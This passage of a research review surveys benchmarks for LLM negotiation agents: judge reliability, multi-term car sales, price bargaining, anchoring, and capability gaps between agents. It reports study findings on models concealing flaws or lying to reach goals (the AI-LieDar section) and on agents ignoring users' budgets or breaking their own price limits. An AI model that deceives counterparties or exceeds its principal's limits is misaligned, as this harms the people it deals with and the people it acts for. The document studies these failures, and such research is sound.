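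People who played the same scenes kept their scores up. One player needed to borrow $3,000 from a friend, a graphic designer, and remembered from a much earlier episode that she was making a lot of drawings for her projects. The player offered to help with the drawings in return for a share of the earnings and got $2,000, where the friend would usually have offered $500. This shows how useful counterparty modelling can be, since the player built the trade on a fact learned before it mattered.

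The comparison favours people in one respect, because each person faced a language model while the models faced other models. When goals are opposed, a person who can persuade a model will score well, but two evenly matched models can't both win. The comparison also covers only five scenes and uses old models.

### How far the judge agrees with people

All these numbers depend on the judge. Zhou and colleagues compared GPT-4's scores with those of human raters on about 200 conversations. When models played the characters, the correlation was 0.71 for goal completion, 0.62 for financial benefits and 0.56 for relationship. It was lower for believability (0.45), knowledge and social rules (both 0.33), and secrets (0.22). When people played the characters, the correlation rose to 0.78 for goal completion but dropped to 0.34 for financial benefits.

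A correlation of 0.71 means that the two sets of marks share about half of their variation, which is respectable given that the human raters agreed only moderately with each other. But when GPT-4's marks differed from the human average, they were more often too high than too low, and its marks for secrets and social rules were often above the range that the human raters gave. GPT-4 was good at judging whether the buyer got the chair but poor at detecting what the buyer did to get it. This weakens the main reason for having seven scores, which is to show what an agent sacrificed to reach its goal.

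Some of the dimensions may also no longer distinguish between models. *One Model, All Roles* (Jiang, Shi and colleagues, 2026) used GPT-5-Chat as the judge and omitted the secrets and financial benefits dimensions from its results because every model scored close to zero on both.

Long conversations are harder to judge. Goel and Zhu found that GPT-4 overrated believability late in a chain of episodes, so they gave it a checklist of eight specific faults, such as repeating sentences or reciting a private goal aloud. Each fault deducts 5 points from a believability score out of 10. Two faults therefore reduce any score to zero, which partly explains the score's steep falls. GPT-4 was still too lenient with the checklist. A human annotator reviewed 50 conversations in which GPT-4 had found no recital of the private goal, and disagreed in 17 of them. Missing this fault is serious because a negotiator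 that recites its goal reveals what it should be hiding.

Wang, Chong and colleagues tested whether a judge's marks stay the same when a conversation is changed slightly. They took 50 conversations and made eight versions of each, with changes as small as an extra space, different punctuation or one substituted word. The variance of the goal scores across versions ranged from 0 to 0.6, and a variance of 0.6 is a standard deviation of almost 0.8 points. A single mark is therefore not very reliable, but averaging over hundreds of conversations removes most of this noise.

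The original check also covered only one judge, a 2023 version of GPT-4. Researchers who switch to a newer model often rely on that result, but it doesn't validate the new judge. When Goel and Zhu tried Llama 3.1 as the judge, it couldn't properly tell good performances from bad ones.

### Strategy or an agreeable partner?

Even an accurate goal score, like any cross-play result, may depend as much on the partner as on the agent. On 259 everyday scenes, Wang, Wang and colleagues found that GPT-5.5 achieved 57.0% of its goals with Qwen2.5-7B as the partner, 64.9% with Qwen3-8B, 75.3% with Qwen3.5-35B and 78.9% with another copy of GPT-5.5. It achieved more of its goals with more capable partners, which suggests that these scenes were not mainly contests, since a more capable opponent should make goals harder to reach.

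Jiang and colleagues say that in SOTOPIA's scenes, one side's gain is typically the other's loss. Zhou and colleagues call most of the scenes fundamentally cooperative, and the results for GPT-5.5 fit that description better. A weak partner can also make both sides do badly. In one scene, GPT-4 had to find out whether it and Llama-2-70b-chat had a friend in common, and failed because Llama kept ignoring the question. High scores in cooperative scenes may show that an agent communicates clearly and keeps the conversation on track, but they are weak evidence that it can do well against someone with conflicting goals.

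A more direct test is to check whether the agreement works. Kang, Wang and colleagues built a benchmark for this, HICO-Bench, in *What Makes a Social Agent's Interactions Effective?* (2026). They were responding to evidence that LLM judges can overestimate agents' social abilities, and cite *SOTOPIA-π* (2024), which used GPT-4's ratings to train agents.

In one HICO-Bench scene, Maya asks her colleague Leo for help with a client pitch, and only Maya knows whether she can attend. If she can, she should present and Leo should review a slide, but if she can't, Leo should present. Every scene has two versions that differ in one private fact and share no correct plan, so an agent that makes the same offer in both must fail at least once. After the conversation, each side separately records what they agreed. The conversation counts as a verified success if a program confirms that the two records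 match and the plan meets both sides' private conditions, and an LLM judge confirms that the conversation supports the plan.

Kang and colleagues tested 13 models with Qwen3-8B as the partner and Qwen3.8-Max as the judge. These are some of the results:

| Model | Goal score (0 to 10) | Plan works | Verified success |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 9.75 | 87.5% | 80.8% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 9.63 | 81.3% | 76.3% |
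| GPT-5.6 Luna | 9.61 | 73.8% | 52.1% |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 9.54 | 87.1% | 82.5% |
| GPT-4o | 9.12 | 62.1% | 51.3% |
| Qwen3-8B | 7.47 | 49.6% | 20.4% |

All the models except Qwen3-8B had goal scores between 9.12 and 9.75, but their verified success ranged from 50% to 83%. GPT-5.6 Luna had a slightly higher goal score than Gemini 3.7 Flash but was far less likely to reach a plan that passed verification. Across all the models, 36% of the conversations that scored 8 or more for goal completion failed verification.

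The partner, Qwen3-8B, is a small model and caused some of those failures. If it wrote down the wrong plan, the other agent failed too. The second check also relies on an LLM judge, though another model, Kimi-K3, agreed with 90% of its decisions. These limitations don't make the goal scores more useful, because those scores are too bunched at the top to separate good agents from mediocre ones. HICO-Bench mostly tests coordination, so researchers need bargaining games with known payoffs to see whether an agent can use what it infers against an opponent with different interests.

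### When one model knows both goals

A cheaper way to produce a role-played negotiation is to have one model write both parts as a script. *Is This the Real Life? Is This Just Fantasy?* (Zhou, Su and colleagues, 2024) compared such scripts with conversations between separate agents that each knew only their own goal. The scripted characters were much more successful at reaching their goals.

A model that writes both characters and can see both goals doesn't have to find anything out. It can have the buyer name a price the seller will accept, or have one stranger mention the one friend they share. This removes the private information that makes bargaining difficult in theory, along with the need to model the counterparty. The dialogue can still look like skilful negotiation, because the characters ask sensible questions and reach agreement quickly. When the researchers trained a model on these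 scripts, its conversations became more natural, but it hardly got better at achieving its goals in cooperative scenes. A reported success rate therefore means little unless the reader knows what information was available to the model playing each character.

### When the truth gets in the way of the goal

Goal scores don't measure how often agents mislead the other side to get what they want, as with the invented rival in the chair example. Su, Zhou and colleagues (2024) measured this in *AI-LieDar*. They gave agents goals that conflicted with honesty, such as selling a car with a known flaw, and had them talk to a simulated human over many turns. Another language model then classified the agents' replies. All the models tested, including GPT-4o and Llama 3, were truthful less than half the time.

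The study counted concealment and evasive answers as failures of truthfulness, as well as outright lies, so the models didn't necessarily lie in the other half. A seller who changed the subject when asked about the brakes, for example, would fail even without claiming that they were new. The researchers could use instructions to steer models towards honesty or deception, but even models told to be truthful sometimes lied.

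These models are long outdated. *Used Car Salesbots?*, the 2026 study of sellers' honesty, examines the same conflict in a setting with prices. HICO-Bench tests current models more narrowly. Its judge looks for false claims that nobody corrects, such as a consultant approving extra work without the authority to do so, and must quote the offending words. GPT-6 Astra's conversations failed the judge's check in 13.75% of tasks. The judge found uncorrected false claims in at most that share of tasks, because the same check also fails conversations that repeat themselves, contradict the recorded plan or contain stray formatting.

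## Bargaining experiments that test whether agents use what they infer

An experimenter who assigns both agents' payoff formulas can compute the best deal available and how far the agents fell short of it, without having to judge whether, say, $85 was a good price for a chair.

Known payoffs also help researchers tell whether an agent did badly because it made poor inferences about the other side, chose a poor offer, or failed to keep to its own limits.

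When a game's payoffs are vague, it is hard to tell whether an agent has made a mistake. *How Well Can LLMs Negotiate?* (Bianchi, Chia and colleagues, 2024) introduced NegotiationArena, an early platform of bargaining games for language models. In one game, an agent with 25 units of X and 5 of Y trades with an agent that has the reverse, and each has the goal of maximising its "total resources". GPT-4 often said it wanted to diversify and offered ten X for three Y. The trade would leave it with seven fewer units, but the model wasn't told how much X was worth relative to Y, so the offer might be a blunder or a reasonable reading of the goal.

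In the platform's price game, the seller earns the price minus its cost of 40, and the buyer earns its limit of 60 minus the price. In 20% of its games, GPT-3.5 seemed to treat selling for exactly 40 as its goal, which would earn it nothing. The models tested are obsolete, but researchers still use the games.

### A car sale with ten terms

The most direct test of whether agents act on what they infer is in *Counterparty Modeling is Not Strategy*. A team at Salesforce had two copies of Qwen3-235B negotiate the sale of a car. The agents had to settle ten terms, of which four were numbers (price, delivery date, down payment and trade-in allowance) and six were options (model, colour, interior, warranty, service plan and accessories).

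Before each negotiation, the researchers drew random weights that set how much each side cared about each term. An agent's score runs from 0 for its worst permitted contract to 1 for its ideal one. An agent that walks away also scores 0, so almost any permitted contract is better than no deal. The experiment is therefore a good test of how well agents choose among contracts, but a weak test of whether they refuse bad ones.

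Some agents also received a list of the other side's priorities, sorted into critical, important and flexible. The list came with advice on how to use it, such as demanding something in return for whatever the other side needs badly. The researchers ran 100 negotiations for each combination of informed and uninformed agents, then repeated the experiment with DeepSeek-R1.

| Who saw the other side's priorities | Qwen3 buyer | Qwen3 seller | Qwen3 no deal | DeepSeek buyer | DeepSeek seller | DeepSeek no deal |
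|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0.650 | 0.446 | 13% | 0.640 | 0.411 | 11% |
| Buyer only | 0.666 | 0.440 | 12% | 0.627 | 0.448 | 5% |
| Seller only | 0.719 | 0.402 | 22% | 0.710 | 0.395 | 10% |
| Both | 0.729 | 0.419 | 14% | 0.681 | 0.440 | 8% |

When only the seller knew the buyer's priorities, the buyer did better and the seller did worse. The Qwen3 buyer gained 0.069 and the Qwen3 seller lost 0.044. With DeepSeek-R1, the buyer gained 0.070 and the seller lost 0.016.

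The seller's loss with Qwen3 is about 1.7 times its standard error, so it could be due to chance. But any gain is probably small, since the 95% interval for the change runs from about −0.095 to +0.007.

The buyer's gain also needs qualifying, because the scores average only completed deals. With Qwen3, the failure rate rose from 13% to 22% when only the seller was informed. If failures count as zero, the buyer's average is about 0.57 without the information and 0.56 with it, while the seller's falls from 0.39 to 0.31. The information may therefore have left the pair worse off. With DeepSeek-R1, the failure rate barely changed, and the buyer still gains after the same adjustment.

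Buyers were ahead even before anyone received a list. When the two sides wanted different options, such as different interiors, buyers running on Qwen3 got their choice in 63% to 91% of cases, depending on the term. Sellers who conceded on the model or the interior didn't get a higher price in return. The average price was within $1,000 of the average when the buyer conceded.

The lists did help in a second set of negotiations, where giving them to both sides cut the average distance to the nearest Pareto-efficient contract from 0.084 to 0.053. The Qwen3 agents used the information to find contracts that suited the pair better, but the seller didn't use it to get more for itself.

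### From a belief to an offer

To find out where the sellers went wrong, the researchers examined individual turns. Both models write out their reasoning before they answer. Another language model read this reasoning and listed what the agent believed about the other side, for example "wants a lower price". A belief counted as correct if it named one of the other side's five most heavily weighted features and got the direction right. By the middle of the negotiation, informed buyers running on Qwen3 scored above 0.7 on this measure. Uninformed agents scored lower, though above chance.

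Two further measures compare each offer with the agent's previous one, after rescaling the terms to run from 0 to 1. The concession score adds up every move towards what the agent believes the other side wants,

*c* = Σ max(0, *d*·Δ),

where *d* is +1 or −1 for the direction the other side is believed to prefer and Δ is the change in the offer on that feature. Own gain is the average movement, in the agent's preferred direction, on the *K* features that matter most to it,

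*g* = (1/*K*) Σ sign(θ)·Δ,

where θ is the agent's own weight on the feature.

Suppose a seller's two main priorities are a high price and a low trade-in allowance, and it believes the buyer wants fast delivery. It moves delivery 0.2 in the buyer's favour, raises the price by 0.1 and leaves the trade-in allowance unchanged. Its concession score is 0.2 and its own gain is (0.1 + 0)/2 = 0.05, so it has charged for the faster delivery. If it had also left the price unchanged, its concession score would still be 0.2, but its own gain would be zero.

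When agents conceded something, their own gain on that turn was typically near zero or negative. When only one side was informed, that side tended to get the least in return for its concessions. Qwen3 sellers moved towards what they believed the buyer wanted, while Qwen3 buyers moved against what they believed the seller wanted. Such a seller uses what it knows of the buyer's priorities to choose what to give away. DeepSeek-R1 sellers behaved the same way, but DeepSeek-R1 buyers were also accommodating, so the buyers' toughness is specific to Qwen3 rather than common to language models in general.

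A negative own gain isn't always a mistake. A negotiator who opens with an ambitious package has to retreat eventually, and may get something in return for a concession a turn later, which *g* would not capture. The instructions may also have encouraged the sellers to give way. They told both agents that making a deal was important, that any deal above the walk-away point was better than none, and, from turn 16, to converge, but they also said never to give things away for free. Repeating the experiment without the pressure to agree would show how much of the sellers' generosity came from the prompt.

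### Making agents write down a trade

A template might help if the agents knew what to trade but weren't trading. In another experiment, both agents had to fill one in before every offer, naming one thing to concede, one thing to demand in return, and a package in the form "I'll give them this if they give me that".

The template didn't make the contracts more efficient. Between informed Qwen3 agents, the average distance to the nearest Pareto-efficient contract was 0.053 without it and 0.058 with it, and DeepSeek-R1 showed no clear benefit either. The share of informed Qwen3 negotiations that failed rose from 13% to 20% with the template. That increase may not mean much, because the same set-up, with uninformed agents and no template, had a failure rate of 13% in one experiment and 5% in the other.

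In one exchange, the buyer offered a 15% down payment in return for a $7,000 trade-in allowance. The seller replied that it could include the accessories but needed the allowance back at $5,000. Each agent proposed a sensible trade, but the seller's undid the buyer's, and neither responded to what the other was asking for. An agent that plans further ahead would consider the other side's likely answer before making an offer.

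### What written reasoning can prove

The belief scores rule out the simple explanation that the informed agents never noticed what the other side wanted. The agents had this information and wrote it down correctly, often before the first offer.

The informed agents had the answer in their prompt, so a high score mostly shows that they could read the list and bring it up at the right moment. The uninformed agents' scores are better evidence of inference. A model can act on a belief it hasn't written down, so the absence of a belief from its written reasoning doesn't prove that it had none. A correct sentence in the reasoning may also have had no effect on the offer that followed. The researchers acknowledge this last problem and conclude that a model's ability to describe something relevant is poor evidence that it will use it.

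The method also requires the agent's written reasoning. *The Price of Thought* (Hakimov, Bernard and colleagues, 2025) notes that GPT-5 does not return its reasoning, so nobody outside OpenAI could score its beliefs this way. Researchers can instead ask the agent for its beliefs every round, then change what it knows and see whether its results improve.

### A counterparty with known rules

Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnosing LLM Negotiation Agents Beyond Deal Rate*, do both with TERMS-Bench, in which the agents bargain over a single price. The simulated counterparty has a hidden price limit, a hidden level of urgency and a stance that is conciliatory, neutral or aggressive. It never accepts a price beyond its limit. Within the limit, it is more likely to accept when the offer is generous, its urgency is high or the deadline is near. If it doesn't accept, it usually moves part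 of the way from its last offer towards its limit, and it moves further when its urgency is high or its stance is conciliatory.

An attentive agent can estimate the other side's limit from those moves. Suppose a simulated seller asks 80, then 75, then 71.25. The first step is 5 and the second is 3.75, so each step is three quarters of the one before. If that continues, the steps will add up to 20, which puts the seller's limit at 60. In the test, the estimate would be rougher because the simulator adds random noise and partly reacts to the agent's concessions.

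Each of the 13 models played 1,800 negotiations. A third of these had no zone of possible agreement, meaning that no price suited both sides. For the rest, Zhang and colleagues report the deal rate, the agent's average share of the surplus in the deals it made, and the product of the two, which they call surplus efficiency. Belief error averages the agent's errors about the limit, the urgency and the stance. For comparison, the researchers also ran simple programs that have no language or beliefs and move a fixed percentage of the remaining distance toward their own limit with every offer.

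| Agent | Deal rate | Share per deal | Surplus efficiency | Belief error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 99.3% | 0.699 | 0.694 | 0.222 |
| GLM-5.1 | 95.1% | 0.721 | 0.686 | 0.218 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 99.7% | 0.641 | 0.639 | 0.271 |
| GPT-5.5 | 99.2% | 0.611 | 0.606 | 0.228 |
| Grok 4.20 | 99.1% | 0.606 | 0.601 | 0.212 |
| Doubao-Seed-2.0-Pro | 99.9% | 0.523 | 0.522 | 0.247 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 52.2% | 0.363 | 0.189 | 0.251 |
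| Program conceding 30% | 99.9% | 0.387 | 0.387 | none |
| Program conceding 1% | 92.2% | 0.296 | 0.273 | none |

Doubao-Seed-2.0-Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 both closed almost every deal they could, but Claude took about 70% of the surplus and Doubao about 52%. A near-perfect deal rate is not evidence of skill, because the program that concedes 30% at a time matched Doubao's. Surplus is more informative, and every model except GPT-4o-mini beat all the programs on it.

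Models with more accurate beliefs didn't reliably get better results. Gemini 3.1 Pro had the largest belief error of the 13 models but came fifth in surplus efficiency. Over ten rounds, the belief error of every leading model stayed flat or grew, even though each new offer from the simulator carried information. Most of the error concerned the simulator's stance, which is less useful for a bargainer to know than the simulator's limit. This may partly explain why belief error predicted surplus so poorly.

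All 13 models did worse when the simulator's messages hinted honestly at its stance than in matching negotiations where its tone stayed flat. The wording never changed the prices the simulator offered or accepted, so a good negotiator should do at least as well with the hints. The loss ranged from 0.009 of the surplus for GPT-5.4 to 0.063 for Claude Opus 4.6 and Grok 4.20, and it was statistically distinguishable from zero for nine of the models. Zhang and colleagues think that friendly messages led agents to concede too much and that pressure disrupted their bargaining. The seller in the car sale had a similar weakness, giving the buyer more when it knew what the buyer wanted.

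### Telling the agent the truth

Because the simulator's rules are known, the researchers could calculate the best way to play against it. They call a player that does this an oracle, though it might do badly against people. The researchers then measured how much of the gap between each model's performance and the oracle's closed when the model received better information.

In one version, the model received the correct probabilities for the simulator's hidden type, given the offers so far. If poor inference was the problem, this should help a lot. In another, the model received the true type, so any remaining gap was a failure to act on correct information.

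GPT-4o-mini gained almost nothing from being given the correct probabilities or the true type. Even with the true type, 98% of its gap to the oracle remained, so its problem was choosing the right action. Claude Opus 4.7 closed only 1% of the gap with the correct probabilities, but with the true type it slightly outperformed the oracle, which is possible because the oracle works with rounded prices. Grok 4.20 closed 18% of the gap with the probabilities and the rest with the true type. Claude Opus 4.6 closed 18% with the probabilities and another 53% with the true type, and the remaining 29% came from choosing the wrong action.

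Claude Opus 4.7 and Grok 4.20 could therefore exploit a fact about the other side when they were certain of it, but struggled when they had only probabilities. This doesn't prove that their own inferences were as good as the correct probabilities, because a model may be bad at using a table of probabilities it is given. When Zhang and colleagues revealed hidden information to leading models in separate tests, the models closed only a limited part of the gap, so Claude Opus 4.7's result may depend on how the researchers presented the information.

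Zhang and colleagues reran the test on 11 of the models with price histories for 831 Amazon products, which made the zone of possible agreement much narrower relative to the range of allowed prices. The ranking of the models stayed fairly stable, with a rank correlation of 0.90 between the two sets of results. Honest hints did less damage in this version, probably because a real product's usual price gave the agents a more reliable guide. The newest of these models date from spring 2026.

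### One price or ten terms

The agents that Deng and colleagues tested also used private information to their advantage when bargaining over a single price, according to the review of earlier work in *Counterparty Modeling is Not Strategy*. Those agents used a much older model than Qwen3-235B, so why would they succeed where the informed car sellers failed?

The number of issues is a plausible answer. If price is the only issue, a seller that knows the buyer's limit is $300 has almost nothing left to work out and can ask for $299. In the car sale, the six terms with fixed options can be combined in 810 ways, even without counting the numeric terms. A seller that knows the buyer badly wants a sedan still has to decide what the sedan is worth to the buyer, what to ask for in return, and whether to bring it up now or later.

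The comparison doesn't settle the question, because the experiments also differed in other ways. The car sellers received a rough ranking of the buyer's priorities, which is harder to use than an exact limit. Their prompts pressed them to agree. They also faced another language model pursuing its own goals, whereas Claude Opus 4.7 faced a simulator with fixed rules. And GPT-4o-mini failed to use accurate information about a single price, so agents may not use what they know even in a simple negotiation. To isolate the effect, researchers would have to test the same models with the same kind of information in negotiations over one term and over ten.

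Some evidence suggests that newer models can negotiate over several issues when they have little reason to hide their preferences. In Deal or No Deal, one of the games Hakimov and colleagues used, two players divide a set of items they value differently. In one example, the items are a book, two hats and two balls. One player openly says it values the balls most, the other says it wants the book, and they quickly find an efficient split. With reasoning switched on, GPT-5 scored 87.9 out of 100 on this game in English and Claude 4 scored 94.4. But in half the games players were told to maximise their joint score, and in the other half the scoring rewarded efficiency, so neither half shows whether a model can use what it knows to get more for itself.

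### The pull of the first number

In the car sale, the opening price predicted the final price much better than either side's weight on price did. This anchoring would explain why knowing the other side's priorities made so little difference.

Ríos, Manrique and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Rationality*, looked for anchoring in NegotiationArena's price game with newer models. Two copies of a model bargained 100 times, with the seller's cost drawn from 20 to 40 and the buyer's limit from 60 to 80. The researchers rescaled prices so that 0 was the seller's cost and 1 was the buyer's limit. The rank correlation between opening and final prices was 0.78 for Claude 4.5 Sonnet and 0.91 for Gemini 2.5 Pro.

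Those figures probably overstate the effect. If every seller opened at 50 and every sale closed at 48, the positions of the opening and final prices would still rise and fall together, because both are measured against the same randomly drawn cost and limit. When the seller's cost is 20 and the buyer's limit is 60, the opening is 0.75 of the way from cost to limit and the final price is 0.70. When the cost is 40 and the limit is 80, they are at 0.25 and 0.20. This concern applies here because Ríos and colleagues also found that sellers repeatedly opened at 50 or another multiple of 5, whatever their costs.

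The habit of opening at round numbers is a clearer and in some ways more useful finding. A seller that asks 50 whether its cost is 22 or 38 reveals nothing about its cost, which can be an advantage. But it also does not adjust its opening to its own cost, and an opponent that has seen the habit can prepare for it.

In both experiments, the agents chose their own opening prices. Sellers that open high may also hold out longer, in which case the opening price would predict the final price without causing it. Assigning the opening price at random and changing nothing else would show whether it affects the final price.

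In *LLM Rationalis?*, Shah, Agarwal and colleagues (2025) compared models with people who had bargained over the same house. The asking price was $240,000, the seller's minimum was $225,000 and the buyer's maximum was $235,000. The median price between people was $230,000, midway between the two limits. The median between copies of GPT-4.1-mini or GPT-4o-mini was $225,000, which left the seller with no surplus. Sellers running on three of the four models often revealed their minimum early, against their instructions, so some buyers didn't need to infer it.

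Shah and colleagues then changed who had the better alternatives and who was under time pressure. A seller with another offer and plenty of time should get a higher price than a desperate one. With GPT-4.1-mini, the median price was $232,500 in both cases. With o4-mini, the strong seller got less ($226,300) than the weak one ($235,000). Removing the description of the house and its neighbours affected GPT-4.1-mini's prices more than any change in bargaining power did, lowering the median to $225,000 in every scenario.

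All four are small, inexpensive models from OpenAI. Stronger models may react more sensibly to bargaining power, as the older model in Deng and colleagues' study did to time pressure.

### Broken budgets

A person who sends an agent to buy something usually cares most that the agent stays within budget. *The Automated but Risky Game* (Zhu, Sun and colleagues, 2025) studied agents that bargain for consumers. Among the failures it found, Ríos and colleagues highlight agents that ignored the user's budget and agents that reached no deal even though their limits overlapped.

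Serious violations, which include prices outside the allowed range, invalid moves and agents breaking their own price limits, were rare in TERMS-Bench. Seven of the 13 models had none in 1,800 negotiations. The worst, Qwen3.6-Plus, had at least one in 2.06% of them. It was also the only model to close a deal when no price suited both sides, which it did about once in 600 attempts. The simulator never accepts a price beyond its own limit, so Qwen3.6-Plus must have broken its own limit in those deals.

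These errors are easier to prevent than poor trades. A few lines of code can block any offer that exceeds the budget, but they can't determine whether an offer within the budget is a good one.

Staying within a price limit doesn't guarantee a profit either. Zhang and colleagues also had agents trade as merchants, with the costs of running a business added. GPT-4o-mini lost money on about a third of the deals it closed and walked away from 66% of the negotiations. It missed 80% of the available profit, compared with 29% for Claude Opus 4.6 and 50% for the best of the simple programs.

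The researchers also linked deals into longer sessions, in which each agent started with $100 and paid running costs. Five models never went bankrupt and finished with an average of $380 to $443. Grok 4.20 averaged $110 and went bankrupt in one session out of four, while GPT-4o-mini averaged about $21 and went bankrupt in half of its sessions. With so few sessions, the models' exact ranking could easily change, but the results show that modest losses on each deal can add up to bankruptcy.

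### Does longer reasoning help?

Many models can reason at length before they answer. Hakimov and colleagues switched this feature on and off in three games, which they ran in English, German and Italian. The games were Deal or No Deal, one in which two players rearrange objects until their grids match, and one in which two players decide what to keep on a sinking balloon. In every game, a model played against a copy of itself.

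Reasoning raised GPT-5's average score from 61.1 to 92.5 out of 100, at almost four times the cost. Claude 4's average rose from 62.6 to 86.6, but its score in the English version of Deal or No Deal rose only from 90.1 to 94.4 because it was already doing well. Claude 4's largest gain in English came in the balloon game, where players have to add up weights and search through combinations of up to 35 items. A version of Llama 3.3 trained to reason scored 15.1, compared with 35.7 for the ordinary version.

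The scores combine how well the players did with how often they finished a game without breaking its format. In Deal or No Deal, a single badly formatted message can end the game, so some of the improvement may come from following the rules more carefully rather than from bargaining better.

All three games also reward results that are good or balanced for the pair. Their results show that reasoning helps two copies of a model find a good joint solution, but not that it helps an agent get more for itself from someone with opposing interests. TERMS-Bench measures how much an agent gets for itself in that situation. Zhang and colleagues set every model that allowed it to very high reasoning effort, and models with almost identical deal rates still differed widely in the surplus they captured.

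## Contests between models of different strength and against people

When two copies of one model negotiate in a simulation, they are evenly matched and represent no one who could lose money. Real counterparties will often be mismatched, for instance when a large firm's agent runs on a leading model and a small supplier's on a cheap one. The stronger agent might find a deal that is better for both sides, or take more from the weaker side. Contests between different agents can show which happens if researchers look at both parties' payoffs.

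### Where the gain comes from

Suppose Ana and Ben must divide a book, a lamp and a rug, and both get nothing if they can't agree. Ana values the book at 50 points, the lamp at 20 and the rug at 30. Ben values them at 15, 50 and 35. Their agents are evenly matched at first and settle on a poor division. Ana then switches to a stronger model.

| Division | Ana | Ben | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the switch: Ana gets the rug, Ben the rest | 30 | 65 | 95 |
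| After the switch: Ana gets the book and the rug, Ben the lamp | 80 | 50 | 130 |
| Nash solution: Ana gets the book, Ben the rest | 50 | 85 | 135 |

The switch gave Ana 50 more points, 35 from the larger total and 15 from Ben. The total rose from 70% to 96% of the best possible, so the switch would look like a success in a study that reported only efficiency, even though it left Ben worse off.

### Stronger agents in three negotiation games

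In *Scaling Laws for Strategic Interactions*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues ran more than 5,000 games with over 30 models to find out how often this happens. In item allocation, the agents divide objects that they value differently, as Ana and Ben do. In treaty bargaining, they negotiate a diplomatic agreement. In participatory budgeting, they have to agree on spending for shared projects. The researchers varied the models' capability, the number of agents (up to ten) and how strongly the agents' interests conflicted.

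The study measured capability by a model's rating on LMArena, a website where people compare answers from two anonymous models and vote for the better one. The ratings use the Elo system from chess, in which a model rated 100 points above another should win about 64% of the votes between them. They measure how much people like a model's answers in general and were not designed to predict bargaining skill.

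A Princeton senior thesis with the same title, *Scaling Laws for Strategic Interactions* (2026), describes the project's measure of extraction, an exploitation index that compares what an agent gets with what a fair outcome would have given it. For item allocation and the accords, the fair outcome is the Nash bargaining solution. By that standard, Ana's stronger agent took 30 points more than its fair share.

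The budgeting game uses Lindahl cost sharing as its standard, under which people pay for a shared project in proportion to what it is worth to them. If a $90 footbridge is worth $100 to one person and $50 to another, they should pay $60 and $30. If the first person has the stronger agent and it talks their payment down to $40, the other person pays $50, which is all the bridge is worth to them. The bridge is still built, and the total benefit is the same.

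As capability rose, the agents achieved more jointly, and the stronger ones also extracted more from the weaker ones, probably because both results depend on the same skills. An agent that works out that Ben cares most about the lamp can use this to find an efficient division, but also to guess that Ben will accept the lamp alone. The car sellers in the Salesforce experiment used their knowledge only to find efficient deals, so an agent that finds joint gains doesn't necessarily claim them for itself.

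Play turned from fair to exploitative at a level of strength within the range of frontier models at the time. Existing models therefore already exploit weaker opponents in these games, and no instruction to do so is needed to explain it. But where the turning point falls depends on the standard of fairness. The Nash solution gives Ben the rug because he values it slightly more than Ana does. Someone who wanted similar scores for both would prefer the division that Ana's stronger agent negotiated, since 80 and 50 are closer together than 50 and 85.

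The type of game also mattered. Zhang, Chen and colleagues report that treaty bargaining absorbed differences in capability more stably than the other two games. The thesis, however, found the strongest signs of exploitation in item allocation and the accords, while agents in the budgeting game were limited more by poor coordination when money was scarce. These findings are hard to reconcile unless "more stably" refers to something other than the split, so it isn't clear that treaty-like negotiations protect the weaker side.

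Stronger competition lowered the agents' combined payoff. If Ana and Ben both valued the items at 50, 30 and 20, for example, their payoffs would add up to 100 however they divided the items, and a skilled agent could gain only at the other's expense. According to a second version of the paper's abstract, more capable models didn't always do better than less capable ones when competition was high. This may be because two agents that both hold out for more sometimes fail to agree. The finding about more capable models deserves less weight than the main trend because the other version of the abstract omits it.

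Letting models reason longer before they answered didn't reliably improve their bargaining. Hakimov and colleagues found that it brought large gains for GPT-5 and Claude 4, but their games rewarded two copies of the same model for finding good joint solutions.

In the thesis's preliminary games with more than two agents, the advantage of stronger models could persist and sometimes grew. Stronger agents benefited from coalitions and from focal points, outcomes that people settle on because they stand out, such as an equal split.

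### When a better model is no advantage

A more capable agent can also make its own principal worse off, because other parties may change their behaviour when they know what it can do. Suppose a supplier could share its production schedule with a buyer, which would save each of them $5. If the buyer's agent is simple, the supplier shares the schedule. A cleverer agent could use the schedule to work out the supplier's costs and push the price down by $7. The supplier would then lose $2 overall by sharing, so it withholds the schedule, and the buyer misses out on the $5 it would have saved with the simpler agent.

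*Understanding Model Selection For Learning In Strategic Environments* (2024) examines in theory whether a self-interested learner that faces other strategic learners should sometimes restrict its own model on purpose. In ordinary machine learning, results keep improving with more data and more expressive models. In the example, the buyer should choose the simpler agent if the supplier can tell which agent the buyer is using. Otherwise, the buyer gains nothing from that choice, and the supplier may withhold the schedule from everyone.

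How much capability helps also varies widely between games. *Choosing LLMs for Strategic Agent Interactions* (2026) tested models on five games and found that the best model differed from game to game. The correlation between model size and performance was 0.66 in Cournot duopoly, where two firms choose how much to produce and the price falls as total output rises. It was 0.24 in Colonel Blotto, where players distribute soldiers across battlefields and the larger force wins each one, and 0.12 in Stag Hunt, where two players do best by cooperating but each is safer acting alone.

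Squaring these correlations shows that differences in scale account for about 44% of the variation in performance in Cournot duopoly, about 6% in Colonel Blotto and about 1% in Stag Hunt. The paper suggests that finding the equilibrium strategy takes more reasoning in Cournot duopoly. In Stag Hunt, the difficulty is predicting whether the other player will cooperate, and a larger model may have no better basis for that prediction.

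A model's provider, the company that makes it, can matter as much as its capability. In *When LLM Agents Negotiate*, the study of buyers and suppliers, agents reached agreement in 98.9% of cases and captured 95.4% of the surplus that fully informed parties could have achieved, but how they divided it varied markedly between providers. Pairing models from different providers had about as much effect as differences in capability among one provider's models, and a provider's typical bargaining style could outweigh a difference in capability.

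The study concludes that bargaining power is "relational, not intrinsic", because the same model may get a large share from one opponent and a small share from another. The agreements it classed as unsafe were consistently concentrated among weaker models. A principal with a weaker agent can therefore lose money through the agent's own errors as well as the opponent's skill.

Those agents also took more than twice as many rounds as the theoretical benchmark. The delay lost them between 21% and 34% of the possible surplus, depending on how patient the parties were. If delay had been ignored, the same negotiations would have scored as almost perfectly efficient.

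### A tournament between prompts

Agents can differ in strength because of their instructions, not just their models. In February 2025, MIT researchers held an online competition in which people from more than 40 countries wrote prompts for negotiating agents. They published the results in *PNAS* in 2026. Walsh explains in *The surprising power of warmth in AI negotiations* that entrants first refined their prompts in a practice environment where agents haggled over a used lamp. They could then test their agent in an unfamiliar negotiation before submitting a final version.

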